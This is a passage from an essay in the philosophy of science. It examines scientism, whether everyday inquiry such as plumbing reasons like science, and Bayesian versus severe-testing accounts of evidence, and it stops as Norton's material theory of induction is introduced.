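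In 2018 Ladyman suggested that science is whatever evolves from current science. This allows for change better than a list does, but it assumes that we already know which current activities are sciences. It is also doubtful that everything that evolves from a science is itself a science. A physicist who takes up astrology may apply excellent mathematics to it without making it a science. Ladyman also proposed that the sciences share a common core. All of them use logic and mathematics, and empirical testing is the final authority in the empirical ones. Turunen and colleagues think this second proposal is much more promising and close in spirit to their own answer.

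### Reasons that others can assess

Turunen and colleagues start from what scientists do with a result, which is to publish it, submit it to peer review and set out the steps by which they reached it. These practices let other people see and judge the reasons for a claim. Turunen and colleagues call the underlying requirement *epistemic evaluability*. They describe it as a "meta-method" because it is a condition that any acceptable method has to meet, not another method alongside experiment or archival research. They think the institutions of science depend on it too, because agreement among scientists is evidence for a claim only if the scientists reached it by a process in which people could examine the reasons.

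They derive twelve theses from this requirement. To see how the main ones work, suppose a historian argues that an undated letter was written in 1850 or later, because its paper has the watermark of a mill that opened that year.

According to the *presentation thesis*, she must present her justification in a form that others can assess, perhaps by showing them the watermark and the mill's records. She need not use words. Someone can prove that he owns a copy of Plato's *Republic* by taking it off the shelf. But a colleague who just senses that the letter is a late one has offered no justification, even if he is right.

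According to the *structure thesis*, every justification has three parts: reasons (here the watermark and the date the mill opened), a conclusion (the date of the letter), and a relation connecting them (nobody can write on paper that does not exist yet). A critic can examine each part separately.

The historian's conclusion is therefore justified only given her reasons and their connection to the conclusion. This is the *conditionality thesis*. If an older mill used the same watermark, her argument fails. She can defend her reasons with further reasons, but she must always assume something, so no justification is final.

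The *applicability thesis* concerns how reasoning bears on its target, here the letter. Other people must be able to tell what would make the conclusion right or wrong, so the historian has to specify alternatives that are incompatible with it, such as a date in the 1840s. If her method supported both dates, it would be useless for dating the letter. Turunen and colleagues do not require proof that a method is free of hidden contradictions, because such a proof may be impossible even for fairly simple mathematical systems. They imagine a person who balances a scale with coloured weights, following rules that give two incompatible answers. The rules remain usable until the person notices the second answer.

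Evaluability is a weaker requirement than Popper's falsifiability, because people have to know what would justify a conclusion but need not be able to test it. Turunen and colleagues call evaluability a necessary condition for all science and admit that it is not sufficient. Homeopathy and astrology meet it, since researchers have evaluated their claims and found that neither works. As Laudan would point out, a condition that is necessary but not sufficient can only exclude things from science.

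To exclude astrology, we therefore need a further standard, such as preferring whichever theory fits our observations better. We must either justify that standard by another one or assume it, and Turunen and colleagues accept that the justifications end in assumptions. If two people share the assumptions, one can show the other that a practice is inferior. If they do not, a supporter of scientism is free to dismiss the practice, but a believer who ranks revelation above observation is equally free to dismiss the supporter. The twelve theses give us no way to decide between them.

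The authors think that evaluability supports only the weak and broad form of scientism. Historians and sociologists also give reasons that others can assess, so the principle doesn't justify ranking the natural sciences above history and sociology. Strong scientism, the view that only science gives knowledge, needs a sharp line around science. Evaluability doesn't provide one, because it is often unclear whether a person has presented a justification well enough for others to evaluate it.

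Even weak scientism needs more than Turunen and colleagues provide. They grant that all good argument requires evaluability, so a competent lawyer meets this condition too. Science would be the best form of inquiry only if scientists met the condition more fully than other people do, or had some further advantage. Turunen and colleagues regard how fully scientists meet it as an empirical question and leave the details to sociologists. Publication and peer review plausibly help. But Turunen and colleagues acknowledge that scientists take a great deal on trust from one another. A court may also examine a single witness more closely than most referees examine a paper.

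### A dilemma from Kuhn

Gurpreet Rattan (2025) argues that scientism depends on a one-sided picture of science. In *Scientism and the Limits of Objective Thinking*, a chapter of the Cambridge volume *Science and Humanism*, he takes scientism to be the view that science sets the limits of objective thinking. He defines objective thinking as thinking with concepts and methods suited to gaining knowledge. He is more interested in whether thinking about ethics, beauty or the ultimate nature of reality can be objective, although it isn't science, than in everyday knowledge, such as knowing that there is beer in the fridge.

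Rattan traces this kind of scientism to the logical empiricists, especially Rudolf Carnap. On Rattan's reading, they valued science because its practitioners accept common methods as authoritative. These methods need not be experimental, so mathematics qualifies too. Kuhn's normal science fits this description well. Researchers learn from the same model achievements, agree about what counts as a solution, understand one another and make steady progress. Someone might understandably want all serious thinking to work this way.

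In a crisis, researchers lose most of these advantages and turn to what Kuhn called extraordinary science. They question the rules they used to follow, split into schools that have trouble understanding each other, and resort to philosophical analysis. Shortly before Werner Heisenberg's breakthrough in quantum mechanics, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli was struggling with atomic spectra and wished he had been "a movie comedian" and had never heard of physics.

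Rattan builds a dilemma on this contrast. If "science" means only normal science, scientism offers an attractive standard, but the thinking that led physicists to relativity and quantum mechanics does not meet it and so was not objective. If "science" includes extraordinary science, that thinking was objective, but science as a whole no longer has the agreed rules that made it look like a good standard. Rattan rejects the first option because such thinking produced scientists' current theories, and it would be strange if the theories were sound but the thinking behind them was not. He concludes that science does not set the limits of objective thinking, so ethics and metaphysics might be objective too, although the argument does not establish that they are.

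Rattan's argument rests on the doubtful assumption that science owes its appeal to agreed rules. A defender of scientism could instead admire science for its long-run results, including those from periods of crisis. She could also say that the physicists of the 1920s, however confused, still published their arguments and let others check them. The philosophical analysis would not have troubled Quine, since he counted philosophy among the sciences. Rattan's argument works best against people who base the authority of science on a settled method. It has little force against weak scientism, whose supporters can accept that other thinking is objective but rank it below science.

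Rattan believes that people can step back from any method proposed as the limit of objective thinking and criticise it, and that while they do so they do not fully accept it. This is convincing for detailed rules, such as those of a particular laboratory science, but less so for epistemic evaluability, because a critic who wants to persuade others that the principle is mistaken must give reasons they can assess. The principle is hard to reject mainly because it requires so little, and for the same reason it does not distinguish a chemist from a careful historian or a good mechanic.

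## Is everyday inquiry the same kind of reasoning as science?

According to the continuity thesis, science and everyday inquiry use the same kinds of reasoning and differ only in degree. This may explain why it is hard to separate the chemist from the historian and the mechanic. Supporters of broad scientism rely on the thesis when they say that a plumber has no way of knowing that rivals science. Some opponents of scientism also accept the thesis, and its defenders disagree about what scientists and other people have in common.

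### Huxley and trained common sense

In his 1854 lecture *On the Educational Value of the Natural History Sciences*, the biologist Thomas Huxley argued that everyday inquiry and science use the same kind of reasoning. He called science "nothing but trained and organised common sense" and thought it differed from ordinary common sense as a veteran differs from a raw recruit. In his view, a policeman who traces a burglar by his shoe marks reasons as Georges Cuvier did when he reconstructed extinct animals from fragments of bone. He also thought that a lady who finds an odd stain on her dress and concludes that somebody has upset the inkstand reasons just as Adams and Le Verrier did when they inferred the existence of Neptune.

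He wanted to defend biology against the charge that it was less exact than physics. He argued that if scientists and ordinary people share their methods, the various sciences are unlikely to have different ones. He listed four methods: observation (including experiment), comparison and classification, deduction, and verification. Suppose a physiologist has shown by experiment that blood circulates in horses. The physiologist sees that a zebra closely resembles a horse and deduces that its blood circulates too. Verifying this requires repeating the experiments on the zebra, though after that most people would accept the same conclusion about a donkey without further experiments.

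Huxley had a good example of why it is worth checking a pattern that has held in every case observed so far. Until 1824, naturalists had found that blood flowed in one direction in every animal whose circulation they had observed, and nobody thought to check the ascidians, or sea squirts. Then von Hasselt looked at a transparent one and saw its heart stop and begin to pump the other way. Huxley later timed these reversals and found them perfectly regular.

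Ordinary people verify things too, though less often. Huxley thought that scientists use with "scrupulous exactness" the methods that everybody else uses carelessly. That seems about right for the zebra, but it understates what the astronomers did. They and the lady both inferred a cause from its effects, but she could not have calculated a planet's position just by being more careful. Adams and Le Verrier also needed Newton's theory, a lot of mathematics and a long record of Uranus's positions.

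### Peirce's four methods

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Peirce describes doubt as an uncomfortable state that we struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry and says that it ends when we reach a settled belief. He distinguishes four ways of reaching one.

People who use the method of tenacity cling to what they already believe and avoid anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, a state or church decides what people must believe and punishes those who disagree. With the *a priori* method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", as Plato did when he supposed that the distances between the heavenly spheres matched the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. With the method of science, people let their beliefs depend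 on something that their thinking cannot affect, so anyone with enough experience who reasoned about it long enough would reach the same conclusion.

Peirce thought that the other three methods tend to fail. People who cling to their beliefs notice that others disagree and may be just as sensible. Those who defer to an authority learn that people in other countries and centuries believed something else, and those who reason *a priori* find that their preferences follow fashion.

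Peirce wrote, "Everybody uses the scientific method about a great many things", and added that people stop only when they do not know how to apply it. He distinguishes good from bad ways of forming beliefs, and on his account everyday thought includes both. A farmer might choose his seed by trial but take his politics from his father. This seems more realistic than Huxley's view, because common sense includes plenty of prejudice. But Peirce is too generous about why people abandon the method. He himself describes people who cling to their opinions because they dread doubt, which is a different failing from not knowing how to test them.

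He also explains why untrained people often reason well. Experience continually corrects them in familiar work, but in an unfamiliar field without such correction, even a powerful thinker goes astray, like a ship on the open sea without a navigator.

### Dewey's pattern of inquiry

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), John Dewey denied that science is "organized common sense" (almost exactly Huxley's phrase), but he believed that scientific and everyday inquiry have the same structure. In *John Dewey's Logic of Science*, Brown treats this general theory of inquiry as the core of Dewey's philosophy of science.

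Course notes from the University of Houston set out the steps of inquiry. When people are in an unsettled situation and do not know how to respond, they begin to inquire by stating a problem. Facts that are already fixed then suggest a possible solution. When a fire breaks out in a crowded hall, for example, people can use what they know about the fire and the crowd to think of a way out. They work out what the idea implies and act on it. The idea helps them decide which facts to look for, and they test it against what they observe. If all goes well, they reach a conclusion that they are entitled to assert.

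Dewey held that everyday and scientific inquiry differ in the problems they address. In everyday life people want to use and enjoy things, so they learn about colours to dye cloth, choose clothes or guess tomorrow's weather. Physicists study the same colours for the sake of knowledge, and describe them by measurable relations that may have no obvious use. This work requires special data and a largely mathematical language, which is why Dewey rejected the phrase "organized common sense".

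Dewey also tells a historical story, part of which he admits is speculative. Herders and farmers needed to track the seasons, and astronomy probably grew out of their observations. Early modern experimenters borrowed the lens, the compass and workshop techniques such as dissolving and distilling. People later absorbed scientific results and methods into common sense, so a modern plumber's everyday knowledge contains a good deal of science. The plumber's success is therefore poor evidence of what people could find out if there were no scientists.

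Dewey's pattern is perhaps too general. A man who looks for water with a forked stick is also in an unsettled situation, has an idea and acts on it by digging. He departs from the pattern only if he ignores what the digging shows.

### Haack's helps to inquiry

W. V. O. Quine's view is close to Huxley's. He thought scientists were mainly more careful than laymen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he believed that both share a "sense of evidence" and that scientific knowledge results from attempts to improve ordinary knowledge.

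Susan Haack (1999), in *Defending Science*, also argues that standards of good evidence do not belong to science in particular. We expect detectives, historians and investigative journalists, as well as physicists, to seek evidence persistently and weigh it with care. She distinguishes these standards from guidelines for conducting an inquiry, comparing them to the rules for judging roses at a flower show, which differ from advice on growing roses. Physicists and historians can therefore share standards of evidence and still work in very different ways. A layperson who shares those standards can still be unable to judge a piece of physics, because that usually takes detailed knowledge of the theory behind it.

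Haack developed this account in a 2003 book. According to Times Higher Education's *Private eye with 'helps to inquiry'*, she thinks scientists stand out for the many "helps to inquiry" they have developed. Her main point, according to Metapsychology's *Defending Science*, is that science has no kind of method that history or detective work lacks. The helps extend what she calls, borrowing a phrase from Gustav Bergmann, "the long arm of common sense". Her account improves on "more careful" because we can count the astronomers' mathematics as one of the helps.

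### The plumber and the dowsing rod

Jerry Coyne and Maarten Boudry apply the continuity thesis to plumbing. Suppose a plumber finds water under a sink and suspects either the supply pipe or the waste pipe. A leak in the supply pipe should produce water even when nobody is using the sink, while a leak in the waste pipe should produce water only when the basin drains. She dries both pipes, waits, then empties a basinful of water and looks again.

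She has looked for the leak by making observations, forming hypotheses and testing them. Boudry concludes that she uses the same methods and forms of inference as a scientist, and adds that her background knowledge is connected to fluid dynamics. She does not publish her result because the problem is easy enough to solve alone and too local to interest a journal. If she used a dowsing rod or magic crystals instead, she would be relying on a different way of knowing, but Boudry says such methods are bunk.

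This is a good reply to anyone who cites plumbers as proof that there are ways of knowing unlike those of science, but it doesn't settle whether to call plumbing science. Coyne and Boudry agree about what plumbers do and disagree only about what to call it. Coyne counts it as "science broadly construed", while Boudry wrote in an earlier version of his essay, which Coyne quotes on Why Evolution Is True, that plumbing "is not a science, but it is continuous with science".

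A plumber who uses a dowsing rod is not necessarily reasoning differently from a scientist. She may well use an electronic moisture meter without knowing how it works, and nobody would call that a separate way of knowing. People trust the meter because they have compared its readings with what they found when they opened up the wall. They could check a dowsing rod in the same way, and if it passed, the plumber could sensibly use it while physicists tried to explain it. She would have a different way of knowing only if she trusted the rod whatever the checks showed, which is Peirce's method of tenacity.

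The plumber's case shows that one successful kind of everyday inquiry resembles science, but Boudry claims that *no* successful kind is detached from it, so he needs a further premise. Peirce offers a reason to believe the broader claim. Our wishes, our rulers' commands and our tastes do not depend on the facts we want to discover, so we have no reason to expect beliefs based on them to match those facts. This is a good argument against magic crystals, but it is less clear what it implies about mathematics, where people seem to learn things by thinking alone.

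### What science adds

The plumber can do without most scientific safeguards because she gets a quick, clear answer when she checks whether the floor under the sink is wet. A doctor has more trouble telling whether a pill relieves back pain. Many patients recover without it, some feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may record doubtful cases as improvements.

Medical researchers therefore compare the patients with a control group who do not get the pill. They also blind the trial, so that neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got it. They use statistics to judge whether the difference between the groups is bigger than chance would likely produce. As Boudry points out, researchers adopted double-blinding after they discovered the placebo effect and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They found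 these weaknesses by investigating people, including researchers, much as they would investigate anything else.

Scientists also have ways to make up for other human limitations. They use instruments to detect things that nobody can see or feel, and mathematical models to work out consequences too complicated to guess. Their rivals look for mistakes that they would rather not find in their own work. They can also start from a record built up over centuries, whereas what a plumber learns about one sink usually isn't passed on.

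Scientists still need ordinary good judgement to use these helps well. *Six Signs of Scientism* (Haack, 2012) describes an epidemiologist who studied the side effects of a drug for morning sickness. He carefully calculated the statistical significance of his results, but he did not separate women who took the drug while the baby's limbs were forming from women who took it later. People outside science use these helps too. Historians used a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to compare the ink in the Gutenberg Bible with the ink in two earlier printed Bibles. The inks matched, and historians now think Gutenberg printed all three.

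### Hoyningen-Huene on systematicity

The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene argues more generally in *Systematicity* (2013) that scientific knowledge differs from other kinds, especially everyday knowledge, mainly by being more systematic. He uses "science" in the broad sense of *Wissenschaft*, and compares scientific and everyday knowledge of the same subject along nine dimensions. Knowledge of the weather can illustrate all nine.

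| Dimension | Everyday knowledge | Meteorology |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | "It has been a wet spring" | Daily rainfall measurements from fixed stations |
| Explanations | Dark clouds brought the rain | A theory of pressure, heat and moisture |
| Predictions | A red sky at night means a fine day | Forecasts calculated from a model |
| Defence of knowledge claims | "I remember it clearly" | Calibrated instruments and estimates of error |
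| Critical discourse | An argument with a neighbour | Peer review and competing research groups |
| Epistemic connectedness | A few separate rules of thumb | Links to physics, chemistry and oceanography |
| Ideal of completeness | Whatever affects the weekend | Records for the whole atmosphere |
| Generation of new knowledge | Things people happen to notice | Satellites and planned observations |
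| Representation of knowledge | Proverbs | Maps, databases and standard symbols |

A science need not do better than everyday inquiry on every dimension, and being systematic means different things in different fields. Mathematicians, for instance, defend their claims by proof, and historians by criticising their sources.

Hoyningen-Huene's account fits the continuity thesis well, because people can be more or less systematic. It also covers the humanities more easily than a list of laboratory techniques does. But systematic work is not always reliable. Astrologers have detailed tables, a technical vocabulary and elaborate rules for interpreting charts. Hoyningen-Huene can reply that we should compare astrology with a science of the same subject, such as the psychology of personality, and that psychology is more systematic overall. He is probably right. Still, we should trust psychologists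 more mainly because they check their claims better, and we would not trust astrologers any more if they improved their databases. For anyone who ranks sources of knowledge, the dimensions of defence and criticism matter much more than the dimension of representation.

### From continuity to scientism

Even if the continuity thesis is true and there is no point at which everyday inquiry stops and science begins, the two ends could still be very different. A village differs greatly from a city, though no sharp line separates them. The lady with the inkstain and the astronomers can use the same kind of inference even though only the astronomers could find a planet with it.

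The thesis also leaves open whether the whole range of inquiry should be called science or common sense. Coyne starts from science and calls good plumbing a broad form of it. Haack starts from common sense and calls her position "Critical Commonsensism". Someone who accepts every fact that Coyne cites could describe physics as a form of common sense that uses expensive equipment. The similarity between science and everyday inquiry supports either name, so Coyne needs another reason to call both of them science.

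Quine accepted both continuity and scientism, whereas Haack accepts continuity but rejects scientism. Part of this disagreement is verbal, since she defines scientism as excessive deference to science. But she also rejects strong scientism in the neutral sense. She credits farmers, sailors, shipbuilders and artisans with a vast body of practical knowledge that she does not call scientific. Her position is consistent, because if a shipbuilder reasons from evidence as a good scientist does, we have a reason to think that he knows something, whatever we call his trade. Continuity therefore counts against the claim that only science gives knowledge if "science" has its ordinary English sense, and supports the claim only if the word also covers shipbuilding.

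Haack is closer to weak scientism than her criticisms suggest. In 1999 she wrote that the natural sciences "have surely been the most successful of human cognitive enterprises", which is close to Mizrahi's view. In 2012 she called it a false assumption that whatever is not science is inferior. These views are compatible because the natural sciences can be the best form of inquiry overall without being the best source of knowledge about shipbuilding.

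## Is scientific reasoning just the weighing of evidence by probability?

Huxley thought that a policeman and an anatomist reason in the same way, and Haack thinks that detectives and physicists share their standards of evidence. Neither offered a formula for how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, but Bayesians believe they have one. If they are right, chemists and plumbers share a method, and a supporter of scientism could try to call it the scientific method.

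Bayesians take their name from Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability was published in 1763, after his death. Philosophers of science took little notice for about two hundred years, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science*. Schupbach explains in *Bayesianism and Scientific Reasoning* that the approach starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees. A plumber may be fairly sure that a drain is leaking without being certain. Bayesians represent her confidence with a number between 0 and 1, and hold that such numbers should obey the rules of probability.

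### Bayes' theorem

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The theorem says:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The upright line means "given", so P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The four terms have names:

- P(H) is the prior probability, or how probable H was before anyone took E into account.
- P(E | H) is the likelihood, or how probable the evidence would be if H were true.
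- P(E) is the expectedness of the evidence, or how probable it was overall. It equals P(E | H) × P(H) plus P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).
- P(H | E) is the posterior probability, or how probable H is in the light of E.

The proof is short. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H) × P(E | H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H | E). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people do dispute whether degrees of belief should be probabilities, and whether a person who learns E should adopt P(H | E) as her new degree of belief in H. Bayesians say yes to both, and call this change of belief updating.

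Comparing two rival hypotheses is often easier. The odds of the first against the second after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second. A ratio of 9 multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by nine, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### A worked example

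We can return to the plumber with water under the sink, using invented numbers. Based on past jobs, she thinks the probability that the water comes from the supply joint is 0.5, from the drain trap 0.3, and from the seal around the basin's outlet 0.2.

She dries everything and leaves the tap off overnight, and in the morning the floor is still dry. A leaking supply joint would probably have wet it, so she puts the likelihood of a dry floor given a bad joint at 0.05. A bad trap or seal would rarely drip with the tap off, so for each of those she puts it at 0.9. Next she fills the basin, and the floor stays dry until she pulls the plug, when water drips. A bad trap would usually behave like this, whereas a bad seal would usually have leaked while the basin was full.

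| | Supply joint | Drain trap | Basin seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of a dry floor overnight | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the first test | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.379 |
| Likelihood of the result with the basin | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both tests | 0.005 | 0.927 | 0.069 |

To get the third row, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.025, 0.27 and 0.18, and divides each product by their total, 0.475. She then uses the results as her new priors and repeats the steps for the second test. This assumes that, for any given source of the leak, the first result does not change the probability of the second. The dry night was equally likely whether the leak came from the trap or the seal, so it did not change their relative odds. The basin test result was nine times as likely if the leak came from the trap as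 if it came from the seal.

No plumber does this arithmetic. Bayesians can reply that a good plumber's confidence changes roughly in line with the arithmetic, and that when it doesn't, she has made a mistake.

### The claim to cover all evidence

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made the best-known case for treating scientific reasoning as the weighing of evidence by probability. Their book *Scientific Reasoning*, first published in 1989, interprets probabilities as "subjective assessments of credibility" (quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, 2018). In *Bayesian reasoning in science*, published in *Nature*, Urbach and Howson (1991) argued that the approach has a sound basis in logic and, unlike its main rivals, treats statistical and deterministic theories in a unified way. Nothing in Bayes's theorem is specific to science, so if it governs reasoning about evidence there, it presumably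 does so elsewhere too. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, approvingly repeats the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's description of Bayesian reasoning as "common sense reduced to a calculus".

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 confident that it won't. If he bets in line with his beliefs, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. He will have spent $1.20 to collect a dollar, whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and people whose beliefs obey the rules of probability avoid it. The physicist Richard Cox derived the same rules without mentioning bets, from general conditions that he thought any measure of rational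 expectation must meet.

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, objects to these proofs in *Why Not Bayes* (2021). He argues that the assumptions of a proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so we might as well assume the conclusion. By itself this is a weak complaint, because it applies to every valid deduction, including useful ones. His more specific objection to the betting argument is better. Norton (2003) observes in *A Material Theory of Induction* that a person can have beliefs about whether the universe began with a big bang while having no interest in betting on it and no way to settle the bet. The Dutch book shows that a gambler should have orderly beliefs, but it is less clear whether it shows the same about a cosmologist.

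### Dowsing rods and track records

Suppose now that the plumber's colleague holds a dowsing rod over the pipes, and that the rod is equally likely to point to the trap, the joint or the seal, wherever the leak is. It points to the trap. The probability of this is one third whichever of the three is leaking, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay as they were.

A different rod might point to the true source 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. If she used it before any tests and it pointed to the trap, the likelihood ratio in favour of the trap over either rival would be 8, and the probability that the trap was the source would rise from 0.3 to about 0.77. A rod that never pointed to the leak would also be useful, because she could rule out whatever it pointed to.

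Physics still matters, because it gives her good reason to doubt that any such rod exists. Suppose she starts with odds of a million to one that the rod is useless rather than 80% accurate. Each correct answer multiplies the odds for the accurate rod by 2.4 (0.8 divided by one third), so sixteen correct answers in a row would bring them to roughly even. By then she should probably suspect that her colleague has been looking for damp patches. That explanation was more plausible than a working rod to begin with, and it predicts the run of successes just as well.

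In probability theory, whether a source counts as evidence therefore depends on its track record rather than its kind. Tea leaves would count if they predicted well, which is why they are central to a later dispute about broad scientism. A mother's hunch that her child is ill counts if she has such hunches more often when the child is ill than when the child is well. Someone who identifies science with Bayesian reasoning can reject astrology because it fails to predict, but has no grounds for rejecting a source just because no scientist uses it.

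### Where the priors come from

The plumber took her priors from earlier jobs. It is harder to say what prior a physicist should have given Einstein's theory of gravity in 1915, since nobody had a record of how often theories like it turn out to be true.

Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, and expect people who start with different opinions to converge as evidence comes in. In the leak example, a plumber who began with 0.9 for the supply joint and 0.05 for each of the others would still finish with about 0.86 for the trap. But an extreme prior can outweigh strong evidence. If someone begins with odds of a trillion to one against a hypothesis and the evidence favours it by a million to one, the odds are still a million to one against it.

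Bayesians also cannot rely on likelihood ratios alone, without priors. Howson gives the example of a fair-looking coin tossed 100 times with an unremarkable result. One hypothesis is that the coin was bound to give exactly this result *and* most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis makes the result certain, while the hypothesis that the coin is ordinary does not, so the likelihood ratio favours the green cheese hypothesis. We reject that hypothesis because its prior is zero or close to zero.

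Objective Bayesians think there is one correct prior, or at least a limited range of acceptable ones. Many of them tried to find it by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which leads to paradoxes because there is often more than one way to divide them. Howson prefers to let the prior reflect virtues such as simplicity and the absence of ad hoc assumptions, and does not insist on an exact number. He says that when the likelihood ratio is very large, any prior that isn't negligible will do.

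This answer seems fair for the great successes of physics but incomplete for weaker evidence, as Howson more or less concedes. It also creates a difficulty for using the theorem to explain why science deserves trust. Howson suggests that the priors might simply follow "the upper end of the scientific hierarchy", but a supporter of scientism who accepts this has already assumed that leading scientists are good judges of which theories are plausible.

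### Old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often support a new theory with already known facts. Philosophers usually discuss the example of Mercury, whose odd orbit had led astronomers to look for the planet Vulcan. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 45 seconds of arc per century remained unexplained, give or take 5. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity implied an additional 43 seconds. According to Howson, physicists regard this as the most powerful of the early tests of the theory.

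But astronomers had known about Mercury's movement for decades. If people are certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, and the theorem makes P(H | E) equal to P(H). By this measure, Mercury's movement gave Einstein's theory no support.

The philosopher Daniel Garber replied that the new evidence for Einstein's theory in 1915 was the logical fact that the theory implies the movement. Howson finds this reply bizarre because it implies that a mathematical truth supported a theory about gravity, and that physicists who cited Mercury's orbit as the evidence were mistaken. Howson's own solution is to calculate how probable the movement is according to each theory, ignoring the fact that anyone has seen it. Einstein's theory makes the observation practically certain and Newton's makes it extremely improbable, so the likelihood ratio is enormous, however old the evidence is.

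Howson's solution matches what sensible people do. If the plumber thinks of a new suspect on Tuesday, she will ask how well it explains Monday's dry floor, and it doesn't matter that she already knows the floor was dry. But these probabilities no longer describe what anyone believes at a given time. Howson accepted this and concluded that only an objective version of the theory could work, although he and Urbach had become known for defending a subjective one.

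### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The plumber's figure of 0.927 for the trap depends on her list of possible causes. Suppose she later notices a pipe just behind the trap that would have behaved the same way in both tests. If she had divided the trap's prior equally between them, each would have ended at about 0.46. Her arithmetic was correct, but she could not have learned from the theorem that her list was too short.

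Lists of hypotheses in science are usually too short. Howson's calculation for Mercury treats Newton's theory as the only alternative to Einstein's, because it was the only one that physicists took seriously. A Bayesian can add the hypothesis "something else" and give it some probability. But there seems to be no principled way to decide how likely Mercury's movement is if the true theory is one that nobody has yet imagined.

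Bayesians can reply that their subject is the assessment of hypotheses, and that no rival account explains how to invent them either; Popper, for example, left invention to psychology. The reply is reasonable, but it means giving up part of the claim that scientific reasoning is *just* the weighing of evidence. Thinking of the theory was most of Einstein's achievement. Once someone proposes a new hypothesis, people also have to give it some of the probability they had assigned to the old ones, and Bayes' theorem has no rule for how to do this.

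### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, thinks Bayesians leave out how hard a researcher tried to find a mistake. Her minimal requirement for evidence, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), is that someone has done something to rule out the ways the claim could be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically bound to agree with the claim.

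One of her examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. Over a hundred patients signed up for chemotherapy that a statistical model was supposed to match to their tumours. Researchers normally check such a model on samples they did not use to build it. A student later revealed that the developers had removed more than half the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When two researchers at another cancer centre kept the test samples separate, the model did no better than chance.

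Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets a stricter requirement. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must have been a high probability of a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. In one of her examples, which van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) discuss in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, engineers measure the temperature of water discharged from a leaking cooling system. They take 100 measurements and find a mean of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150 or less, more than 97% of such samples would have given a lower mean, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. The claim that it is above 153 has not, because if the true mean were exactly 153, 84% of samples would have given a mean higher than 152. The severity of the test for that claim is therefore only 0.16.

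Mayo objects that a likelihood ratio depends only on the data the researchers got, not on what their method would have produced in other circumstances. Researchers might find that a drug has no overall benefit, then search the results by age, sex, occupation and so on until they find a group of patients who did better on the drug than without it. The hypothesis that the drug helps this group fits the data much better than the hypothesis that it helps nobody. Yet if they test twenty independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one such group even when the drug is useless.

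A Bayesian might answer that the claim about the chosen group deserves a low prior. Mayo rightly objects that the problem is the test, which would be flawed even if the claim were plausible. A better Bayesian answer is that the evidence includes the whole search, so the nineteen groups without a benefit count against the drug. This answer works only when researchers report the nineteen failures, which gives Bayesians the same reason as Mayo to want them to register their plans in advance.

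The two sides disagree more deeply about whether it matters when a researcher stops collecting data. If he tests after every new observation and stops at the first conventionally significant result, he is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no effect. Mayo says the researcher has to take this stopping rule into account. Many Bayesians say the same data provide the same evidence whether or not he planned to stop there. Bayesians do have some protection against error. If someone specifies two exact hypotheses beforehand and one of them is true, the chance of a result that favours the false one by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. Mayo answers that in practice hypotheses are rarely so exact, and researchers often choose them after seeing the data.

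Van Dongen and colleagues accept that severity matters and try to explain it in Bayesian terms, by how specific a prediction is. They borrow a comparison from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts exactly which three days. In a month of 30 days, 4,060 patterns of rain fit the vaguer theory and only one fits the more precise theory, so the precise theory's success is far more impressive. They object that Mayo's definition does not require such risky predictions. Their comparison explains why Einstein's prediction was worth testing, but it does not address the Duke trials, where the developers could have made precise predictions and still thrown away the samples that didn't fit.

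Mayo's standard, like Bayes' theorem, also applies outside science. In Norton's example, a lamp works after you change its bulb. The claim that the old bulb had burnt out has then passed a severe test, because a new bulb would be very unlikely to fix any other fault. The plumber's test with the basin was fairly severe for the same reason. If Mayo is right, good scientists and good plumbers still share a way of reasoning, though Bayesians have misdescribed it.

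### Norton's material theory

Norton's objection, unlike Mayo's, applies to every proposal for a universal rule, including hers. In his 2003 paper he compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

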